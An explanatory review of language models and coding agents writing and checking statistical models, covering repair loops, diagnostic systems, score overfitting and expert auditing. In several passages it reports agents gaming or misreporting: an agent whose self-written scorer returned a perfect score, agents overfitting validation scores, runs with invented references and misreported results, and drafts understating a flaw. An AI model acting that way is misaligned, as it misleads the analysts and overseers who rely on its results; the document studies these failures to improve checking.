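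These rates describe first drafts. A human statistician given the same neutral description might also start with a Poisson model, and would discover the over-dispersion only after looking at the data. The rates are a reason to check first drafts, but they aren't evidence that the language models would have missed the over-dispersion if they had seen the data.

### Why "all tests pass" can prevent a repair

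Xu and colleagues built a repair loop in which a language model uses the results of checks to correct its program. Software fits the program and runs the checks. If any check fails, the language model receives the program and a message, and writes a new version. The loop ends when every check passes or after three repairs.

One experiment compared three messages on four planted faults that nobody could find from the code alone. The first message was only a warning that the model might be misspecified, with a request to correct it. The second was a report that all unit tests had passed. The third described the diagnostics in plain language, for example that the spread of the data was far outside what the model predicted, but did not name the remedy.

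| Language model | Warning only | "Unit tests pass" | Diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 33% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 75% | 83% |
| All models pooled (228 attempts per message) | 36% | 27% | 46% |

The percentages for Claude are each based on just 12 attempts (9, 3 and 12 repairs), so the pooled results are much firmer evidence. In the pooled results, 29 attempts succeeded with the warning but failed with the unit-test message, and 10 did the reverse. Chance would rarely produce such an imbalance (p = 0.003).

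Xu and colleagues call the warning-only condition "no feedback" and conclude that a passing test gives the language model false confidence. That is plausible, but the warning suggested that something was wrong, and every program in this experiment was faulty. Part of the difference may therefore have arisen because the warning encouraged models to change the program, not because the unit-test message made repair less likely. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern, repairing 75% of the programs with the unit-test message and 58% with the warning.

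Another advantage of the diagnostics is that a program that passes the checks is left unchanged. A general warning could prompt a language model to rewrite a program that was already correct, as many are in practice.

The researchers then applied the loop to 98 misspecified programs that seven of the more capable models had written from scratch:

| Feedback | Repaired |
|---|---|
| Diagnostics | 84% |
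| Review by another language model | 71% |
| General checklist for Bayesian analysis | 63% |
| Summary of the data | 46% |
| Warning only | 46% |
| "Unit tests pass" | 36% |

A reviewer that read the code and a summary of the data did fairly well, but measuring the misfit worked better. Diagnostics did not help every language model. The small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rarely managed to turn a correct description of the misfit into a better distribution, and on the planted faults, GPT-5.5 did no better with diagnostics than with the warning.

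### Three systems built around diagnostics

Other researchers have built similar checks into systems that write Bayesian programs. *AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026) gave a coding agent a data set and let it improve a model step by step. *RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) used small open-weight language models and replaced parts of programs that failed. *AI4BayesCode* (Zou, Jiang and Chen, 2026) checked whether generated samplers correctly implemented a model the user had described.

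| System | Who chooses the specification | Data used in the checks | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoStan | The agent | The user's data, with some held out | The agent reads the results and revises the model |
| RefineStat | The language model | The user's data | Software discards the likelihood or prior and has the language model write another |
| AI4BayesCode | The user | Data simulated from the requested model | The agent revises the code |

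#### AutoStan

The agent, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, wrote a model in Stan and revised it. After each change, it received the model's score on held-out data and the sampler's diagnostics, then decided whether to keep the change. It could run the scoring program but could not read its code or the test data. The score was the negative of the predictive density, so lower was better.

On 500 simulated observations with about 6% outliers, the agent began with a straight line and normal errors, which scored 2.16. Switching to a curve and a Student-t distribution, which tolerates outliers, improved the score to 1.32. Later the agent modelled the outliers as a separate group and reached 1.23, compared with 1.14 for the true process. When it tried to estimate the outliers' spread as well, the chains labelled the groups differently, R-hat rose to 1.52 and the score worsened to 1.35. The agent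 went back to a fixed spread.

Dürr concludes that the score and the sampler diagnostics are both essential. The example supports this, but Dürr did not run AutoStan without the diagnostics, so their separate contribution has not been measured.

#### RefineStat

RefineStat first prevents invalid code, such as giving a distribution a parameter it does not have. This raised the share of runnable programs from about 11% to 50%. It then applies seven checks, including R-hat, divergences and effective sample size (the number of independent draws that would carry as much information as the sampler's correlated ones). Among programs that pass at least five, it picks the one with the best estimated predictive score.

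A search should check the sampler's diagnostics before it compares scores. In one task, a search that used only the score would have chosen a program that Llama 3 wrote on its own, which scored −21.6, much better than RefineStat's −152.3. But that program had an R-hat of 4.13 and 1,634 divergences, so its draws did not represent the posterior and its score was meaningless.

The checks are still somewhat lenient, since a program can fail two of the seven and qualify. They mostly test whether the sampling and the score are reliable, so a Poisson model of over-dispersed counts could pass most of them. The system would then reject it only if the language model proposed a better model.

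#### AI4BayesCode

Zou and colleagues check the code for 26 common mistakes before running it. One of these is leaving out an intercept (constant) that the user asked for. The check would not catch a missing constant that the user never requested, which was the problem in the choice-modelling study.

The system then runs two chains on data simulated from the requested model and applies R-hat and posterior predictive checks. They test whether the sampler is implemented correctly, but not whether the model suits the user's data. A Poisson sampler would pass even if the user's real counts were over-dispersed, because the simulated data come from a Poisson model.

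They seem to work well for that purpose. Using Claude Opus 4.7, the system produced samplers for all 136 models in the test. Zou and colleagues compared 133 of them with trusted implementations by calculating R-hat between one chain from each. The typical R-hat was 1.01 or lower for all but one.

To see what the checks contributed, one study generated 80 samplers with validation switched off and checked them afterwards. Only 43 passed the check against a list of mistakes, and 28 of those also passed the tests on simulated data. The other 52 did not necessarily give wrong answers, because some items on the list concern efficiency or require comments in the code.

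Newer language models are more reliable without help. When Zou and colleagues asked for samplers without using their system, comparing each sampler with the trusted version gave an R-hat of 1.01 or more for 23 statistical models with Opus 4.7 but only 7 with Opus 5.

A sampler that passes validation can still be wrong. In a trial with GPT-5.5, one sampler passed and had an R-hat of 1.001 against the trusted version, yet its 95% intervals contained the true values only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the trusted sampler. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that undetected errors can remain and recommend further checks before using a sampler for final conclusions.

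### Errors that can pass every check

A model can predict well and still estimate the wrong causal effect. Xu and colleagues point out that no predictive check can distinguish between two programs that make the same predictions but assume different causes. For example, the model in which first-class comfort made the cost coefficient positive could pass such a check, because fares in the held-out data never rise without better seats.

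Bad data preparation can go undetected for a similar reason. If a script turns missing incomes into very low ones before splitting the data, the held-out part contains the same false incomes, and a model that predicts them scores better. A posterior predictive check might reveal that there are too many tiny incomes. But an agent could make the check pass by building the mistake into the model as a separate group of very low earners, much as the AutoStan agent did with genuine outliers.

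The scoring code can be wrong too. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes an agent that wrote its own evaluation for a prediction contest. Its code stored the correct answers as text but gave the scoring function the numbers 0, 1 and 2 as the possible answers. The function found no matches and returned an error of zero, a perfect score, so the search treated an ordinary model as the best one. Keeping the scoring program out of the agent's control, as AutoStan did, prevents this particular failure.

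Automatic checks miss some errors because nobody chose a statistic that would expose them. If the same language model writes the specification and selects the checks, it may miss the same feature of the data both times. A second language model can miss it too, and the AI auditor of repeated analyses missed reversed conclusions that a simple comparison of signs caught. A model that predicts an extremely wide range of outcomes will cover almost any data, so it may also pass posterior predictive checks, although its held-out density should be worse.

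### When an agent searches against the score

Held-out data give an honest score the first time. If an agent tries many models and keeps whichever scores best, it also selects for luck. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, define the resulting bias as

bias = estimated score of the chosen model − its true expected score

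Suppose several models are equally good and their scores contain independent random errors with standard deviation σ. On average, the best-scoring of 10 models will look 1.54σ better than it is, and the best-scoring of 100 will look 2.51σ better. Similar models share much of their error, so this overestimate is usually smaller, and it hardly matters when one model is much better than the others.

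McLatchie and Vehtari advise extra care when the difference in total log score is below about 4. AIC estimates −2 times the same quantity, so that threshold corresponds to about 8 AIC points. In the choice-modelling study, the best AICs of Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet differ by about 2 points, so they are practically tied.

The AutoStan agent made several choices on margins smaller than this. On one simulated data set, it improved its score from 1.4036 to 1.4014 in four steps, finishing ahead of the true model's 1.4039. Over 200 test observations, this improvement totals 0.44 in log score. On another data set, it added a bend to a relationship that was straight, for a gain of about 0.76. Dürr attributes both results to mild overfitting of the test data.

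*cua-speedrun* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A coding agent looked for a way to estimate an AI model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent had results from six models and could see only its validation error, not its error on a seventh, hidden model. Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the hidden model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

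Repeated use of a validation set doesn't always cause overfitting. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let Claude agents search for better machine learning models on eight large data sets, sometimes for several hundred rounds. When the agents received only scores, their gains carried over to hidden data. When the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, their results were more than 10% better on the validation data than on the hidden data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

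Data size probably explains much of the contrast. Their validation sets had at least 5,000 observations, while AutoStan's test sets had 30 to 200 and the *cua-speedrun* agent had six models.

Bertran, Roth and Wu also tested a safeguard, in which the agent learns only whether each new model beats the best so far. The agents did as well with this as with full scores. Because so little information passes to the agent, the researchers could also calculate a limit on overfitting:

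ε_j = √[ln(2N_j/δ_j)/(2n)]

Here ε_j is the largest likely gap between the validation result and the true one at the j-th improvement, N_j is the number of possible feedback histories up to that point, δ_j is the accepted chance of error, and n is the number of validation observations. The formula applies to measures between 0 and 1, such as accuracy. With 5,000 observations, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, ε_j grows from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. With 200 observations, it would grow from 12 to 24 points, which is too large to tell most competing models apart.

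For small data sets, Dürr suggests cross-validation, which holds out a different part of the data in each round, or replacing the test set from time to time. Setting aside some of the data until the search is over would give one score that the agent could not have overfit.

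## What does a human expert still have to check?

Someone who receives a finished estimate has to decide whether to trust it. o3's best specification for the intercity trips is a good practice case because Sfeir and colleagues re-estimated it and confirmed the result. The reported log-likelihood is −981.80, with an AIC of 1,977.61 and a BIC of 2,011.96, for 1,000 choices.

### Auditing one result with a calculator

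The audit starts with the written specification, which determines how many parameters there should be. The utilities for the car and the bus are

V_car = (b_time + b_business × business) × time_car + b_cost × cost_car

V_bus = ASC_bus + (b_time + b_business × business) × time_bus + b_cost × cost_bus + b_access × access_bus

where business is 1 for a business trip and 0 otherwise. Air and rail have the same form as the bus, each with its own constant. That makes three constants, one coefficient each for time, cost and access time, and one interaction, or seven parameters in total. The AIC should imply the same number:

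k = AIC/2 + LL = 988.805 − 981.80 ≈ 7.0

The BIC gives a second count. Subtracting the AIC formula from the BIC formula removes the log-likelihood and leaves

BIC − AIC = k × (ln(N) − 2)

The difference between the BIC and the AIC is 34.35. Dividing it by ln(1,000) − 2, which is 4.908, again gives a k of 7.0. If N were 500, the number of travellers, k would be 8.15, which isn't a whole number, so this BIC uses the number of choices, 1,000, as N.

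An auditor has to allow for rounding. With seven parameters, a log-likelihood of exactly −981.80 gives an AIC of 1,977.60, which is 0.01 below the reported value. An unrounded log-likelihood of −981.804 reproduces all three figures.

The log-likelihood should also be better than guessing. Every traveller had two to four modes available, so a model with no information gives each mode a probability between one-half and one-quarter. Its log-likelihood must lie between

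1,000 × ln(1/2) = −693 and 1,000 × ln(1/4) = −1,386

The reported log-likelihood of −981.80 falls inside this range, so the range alone can't show whether o3's model beats guessing. To check that, the auditor needs the columns that record which modes were available. Apollo's printout, which uses those columns, gives a log-likelihood of −1,170.86 for equal probabilities, equivalent to about 3.2 options per choice. o3's model beats that by 189 points. It also beats the model with only constants (−1,085) and the six-parameter textbook model (−1,030.97), but that was expected because it contains both as special cases.

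This arithmetic can catch human errors too. In the study's tables, one of Llama 4 Maverick's specifications has a log-likelihood of −1,030.97 and an AIC of 2,073.97. With six parameters, the AIC can be at most 2,073.95, even allowing for rounding. Other language models' rows list 2,073.93 for the same fit, so somebody probably mistyped a digit.

Inconsistent figures prove that something is wrong, but consistency is only weak evidence that the figures are right. If o3 had invented a log-likelihood of −975.00, it could have calculated a matching AIC of 1,964.00 and BIC of 1,998.35, and the figures would have passed every test above. An expert has to fit the specification to the data to find out whether the maximum log-likelihood is −981.80 or −975.00.

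### Fitting the model again

o3 estimated its models in Python, and Sfeir and colleagues refitted them in Apollo, which runs in R. The log-likelihoods and coefficients matched, with differences of less than 1% for a small number of values.

Two packages should match more closely on some quantities than on others. The log-likelihood of a simple logit has a single peak, so they should agree on its maximum to about two decimals. A 1% tolerance would allow a difference of almost 10 points, twice the improvement from giving each mode its own time coefficient in the textbook model. Standard errors can differ by more for good reasons. For example, one package may account for each traveller having made two trips, while the other treats all 1,000 choices as independent.

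The second fit should start from the original data file and the written specification. If the auditor reuses the agent's prepared data, any mistake in the preparation will be in both fits and the results will agree. The meta-analysis with made-up weight gains would have passed such a refit.

### The checks in order

Refitting is one of eight checks that together cover the failures described so far.

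| | Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the reported numbers in the execution log | Invented, default or miscopied numbers |
| 2 | Refit the written specification in a second package | Code that fitted something else |
| 3 | Count the constants and find the one fixed at zero | Missing or surplus constants |
| 4 | Refit from several starting values | A search that stopped early, redundant parameters |
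| 5 | Work out signs and magnitudes for each kind of traveller | Swapped columns, omitted variables, unstable ratios |
| 6 | Score the model on travellers left out of the fit | Overfitting |
| 7 | Repeat the original request | A result that depends on an unstated choice |
| 8 | Keep the prompts, model version and settings | A result that nobody can trace or repeat |

The early checks come first because the later ones are pointless without them. For example, an analyst has no reason to interpret a cost coefficient that no program produced. The last check is the exception, because the analyst has to start saving the records before sending the first request. Sfeir and colleagues published the whole transcript of o3's first experiment, so anyone can still look up what the model ran even though OpenAI has withdrawn it from ChatGPT.

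For the fourth check, the auditor compares the log-likelihoods and the coefficients. If every start gives the same log-likelihood and coefficients, the fit is probably sound. If the log-likelihoods agree but the coefficients differ, the model has redundant parameters. If the log-likelihoods of a simple logit differ, at least one search stopped too early.

The fifth check raises two questions about o3's result. First, the study's table gives a single value of time, £0.198 a minute or about £11.90 an hour, but the interaction gives business travellers a different time coefficient, so the auditor should calculate a value for each group. Second, the tables for the two experiments begin with the same three values of time (0.197, 0.198 and 0.262), although the third specification has a log-likelihood of −1,083.68 in one table and −1,026.81 in the other. This looks like a copying error. It doesn't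 affect o3's best specification, which has the same value in both tables, but a refit would quickly show whether the repeated values are correct.

The choice-modelling study did not include the sixth check, and its step-by-step prompts told the language models not to split the data. Anyone who adds the check should leave out whole travellers instead of single trips. If a random fifth of the trips is left out, about 80% of those trips will have the same traveller's other trip in the data used for fitting. This can make the model look better at predicting new travellers' choices than it is.

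### Letting software do the estimation

Some of these checks become easier if the language model never estimates anything. *An Agentic Approach for Active Data Collection, Travel Behavior Modeling* describes such a design. The researcher states the outcome, the candidate variables, the permitted families of models and the validation plan. A language model may turn these instructions into a formal specification or code, but a statistical package does the estimation and returns the results, diagnostics and an execution log as structured files. The raw data stay unchanged, and a researcher must approve any revision, which becomes a new version. The design also keeps each person's answers together, either in the fitting data or in the test data, to avoid the problem of the two trips.

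In the one application so far, the package Biogeme estimated a multinomial logit from 454 answers by 92 student commuters in Montreal. The application shows that the design is workable but not how many errors it prevents, because the researchers didn't compare it with one in which a language model reports its own estimates. A language model that writes the code can still put the bus times into the rail utility, and the package will then accurately estimate the wrong model. It would be safer to have the language model fill in a fixed form that lists each utility term by term, and let a tested program translate the form into code.

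Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, measured the effect of a similar separation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out whole research projects on four social and health data sets. In one version, it also wrote the code for preparing the data and estimating the models, and nobody intervened. In the other, fixed code did both jobs, and a person had to approve the research question, the strategy for establishing cause and effect, and the final publication. The person made the first two decisions before seeing the final estimates.

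Three expert reviewers found a critical failure in 72 of 100 runs of the first version and 16 of 100 runs of the second. Most of the failures in the first version were invented references, misreported results, questions that could not be answered with the data, and weak causal strategies.

The drop from 72% to 16% is partly due to the scoring, which counted a run as a success if the person refused to publish it. In one such run, the language model tried to estimate the effect of rural health insurance on inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents. A programmed test showed that the two groups were already diverging before the insurance began. The language model's early drafts understated the problem, and the person eventually rejected the study. Stopping a bad study is useful but doesn't improve the analysis, so a better measure of the quality of the work is the share of runs without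 a credible causal strategy, which fell from 69% to 35%.

In another 80 runs, the researchers switched the fixed code and the human approvals on and off separately. The table shows how many runs failed.

| | Human approvals | No human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Code written by the language model | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Overall, fixed code reduced failures from 23 of 40 runs to 11, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Human approvals reduced them from 21 to 13, which is weaker evidence of an effect. With fixed code already in place, approvals changed the number of failures by only three, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

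### How often do people find the errors?

Expert oversight works only if experts notice mistakes, and controlled studies suggest they miss most of them. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, built a test into the World Bank's recruitment of researchers. The 1,036 candidates, nearly all with a master's degree or studying for one, analysed data from an invented trial of a teaching programme. The file coded missing test scores as 99, as the data dictionary explained, a problem similar to the income bug described earlier.

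The programme had no real effect. Candidates who left the 99s in estimated effects of about +0.15 standard deviations in one state and −0.16 in the other. They had just read about six real trials with positive effects, so the negative result should have surprised them.

Only 7.8% of candidates who had shown they could run a regression noticed the 99s when the first result was the positive one they expected. Skill helped a little. Among all candidates who saw the positive result first, 9.6% of those who scored above average on the earlier questions noticed the 99s, compared with 3.9% of the rest.

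Ferman and Finamor conclude that people are almost 20% more likely to find an error when it produces an unexpected result. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people rarely find the error at all. The comparison they planned in advance gave a difference of 1.0 percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.61). The 20% comes from a more precise estimate they devised later, which gave a difference of 1.4 points (p = 0.05). If the effect is real, it is a problem for the fifth check, because people would be less likely to look for mistakes when the value of time is plausible.

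#### Teams with and without ChatGPT

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested whether AI helps people find errors. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper, look for coding errors and propose two further tests of its conclusions. Human-only teams worked without AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, code or data themselves.

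| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good further tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors as teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant. Major errors were those that could affect the paper's claims, such as a wrongly defined variable. One possible explanation is that people stop looking for errors because they assume the AI has already checked. But the two groups missed similar shares of the errors that the organisers already knew about, so the harm from AI assistance is uncertain.

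On average, teams missed 85% of the known errors. A rough calculation from the published differences between the groups suggests even the human-only teams missed nearly 80%. The teams knew they were looking for errors and had most of a working day, more than many reviewers get.

The AI results are out of date because the events took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Alizadeh and colleagues have since shown that AI coding agents can reproduce social science findings, but that is little evidence that they can find errors. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) proposes to overcome the weakness of AI-led teams with a system that runs its code and revises it until the output matches the published results. This should fix code that crashes, but if the published number is wrong, the system will keep revising until it reproduces the mistake.

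#### Errors in AI-written analyses

People in both experiments examined data or code that humans had prepared. The evidence on AI-written analyses is less precise but similar. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports a study of marketing and sales professionals who read plain-language explanations of analyses by a language model. The researchers warned them repeatedly that the AI often made mistakes and asked them to find some. The participants still frequently missed serious flaws, many of which could be recognised without technical knowledge.

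Few scientists who write code describe checks that would expose an error that doesn't stop the code from running. In the survey behind *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 53% of researchers' accounts of checking AI-written code mentioned running it, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. Researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to which checks they had done. They described their checks from memory, so some may have done more than they reported.

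A second opinion from a language model can also reinforce a mistake. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites an experiment in which people gave more weight to wrong AI estimates when these agreed with their own initial errors. For example, a modeller who has forgotten that rail passengers need time to reach the station may be reassured when the language model's specification also omits access time.

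People seem to catch some errors that agents miss. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) counted who caught each error in three experiments run by a person and a team of agents. Between 8% and 18% of all corrections came from the person catching an agent's error. Catching these errors often required scientific judgement or looking at the experiment's output, particularly plots. The count includes only errors that someone noticed, so it doesn't show how many both the person and the agents missed.

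### What professional bodies ask for

Recent guidance is more about who is responsible than how to check AI output. In its *Statement on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Royal Society commits to the principles that people remain responsible for critical scientific judgements and that AI outputs must be "validated, reviewed and reproducible". The Statistical Society of Australia's *SSA Statement on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) offers principles for statistical work that analysts should apply alongside their own institution's policies.

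The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation says in *State of the Statistical System 2026* that producers of official statistics should apply the existing Code of Practice to AI as they would to any other statistical method. The regulator is updating its guidance on models to cover AI, including quality assurance, human oversight and clear accountability. According to *Supporting the adoption of AI in government statistics*, senior government statisticians formed a steering group at the start of 2026 to find and fill gaps in the guidance.

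Treating AI like any other method makes sense for a fitted model, because refitting works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the specification. "Human oversight" is harder to apply because the term covers very different checks. A manager who signs a summary and an analyst who refits the model from the raw data could both claim to have provided it, but only the analyst would have noticed that the log-likelihood was wrong.

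### Must an expert approve every model?

Sfeir and colleagues argue that experts are still needed in developing, interpreting and validating models, because some of the specifications they tested had faults such as missing constants. Brodeur and colleagues likewise call expert judgement indispensable for now. However good the language models are, somebody has to answer for a decision about a railway, and that person should understand the statistical model behind it.

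But approval does little to reduce errors if the expert rarely finds them. Suppose that 20% of analyses contain a serious error, and that a reviewer catches 15% of those and never rejects a sound analysis. The share of approved analyses with a serious error is then

(0.20 × 0.85) / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 17.5%

The review reduces the risk only from 20% to 17.5%. If the reviewer caught 90% of the errors, the risk would fall to 2.4%. Review is also expensive. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce a single economics study, and an agent can produce hundreds of specifications in a day.

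The opposing position is that capable agents with good diagnostics can do the technical checking, leaving experts to judge only whether the model serves its purpose and whether the results are plausible. Some evidence supports this. As the previous section described, diagnostics helped language models repair most of their misspecified Bayesian programs. Agents can also compare a report with its code in more detail than most people would. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a scientist describes an AI reviewer that read the code behind a paper and found two discrepancies. The paper reported 1,000 random rounds of cross-validation and nine predictors, but the code ran 68 fixed rounds and contained only seven of the predictors.

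Zhu, Wang and Zhang offer a mathematical version of this position. They ask what share λ of a researcher's attention should go to a checkpoint for one task instead of general supervision:

λ = (1/a) × ln(c × n × a / g)

Here n is the number of candidate results the language model produces, c is larger when their quality varies less, a is how much attention helps at the checkpoint, and g is how much it helps in general supervision. When c × n × a is no larger than g, the best share of attention for the checkpoint is zero, so the task doesn't need one. For example, with c = 2, a = 3 and g = 10, the best share is 37% for five candidates and zero for one. The formula shows that full automation could sometimes be right, but nobody has measured these quantities for real tasks, so it can't yet be used to identify which ones.

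The model also predicts that the whole structure helps most with unfamiliar data, and the experiment partly supports this. The improvement was largest for population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where failures fell from 88% to 16%. But it was smallest for a Chinese survey of retirement that appears less often in the medical literature than the other two data sets, so familiarity alone can't explain the size of the improvement.

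The second position is weak because plausibility is harder to judge than it sounds. An expert who sees only the final value-of-time estimate can't tell whether a script treated missing fares as zero. Miao, Pritchard and Zou also found that reviewers who didn't know an AI had produced the analyses could approve ones that contradicted each other. The expert also has to state the purpose of the analysis at the beginning, as the child-welfare tasks showed.

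The evidence therefore favours dividing the work by type of error. Software should do the checks that compare one record with another, such as matching a report to its log, refitting a model or searching the data for codes like 99. People are bad at these, and software doesn't get tired of them. For the intercity model, the expert would still have to decide several things that the 1,000 choices can't settle:

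- whether the value of time is for appraising a faster train or for setting fares
- whether it is acceptable that a rail fare increase sends passengers to the other modes in fixed proportions
- whether the rail constant will still apply after the operator replaces its trains
- whether £12 an hour is believable for these travellers

The expert should write down the range of values they would believe before seeing the estimate, because it is easy to justify a number after seeing it. An organisation that relies on expert reviews can also test them by planting errors in some analyses and counting how many the reviewers find.
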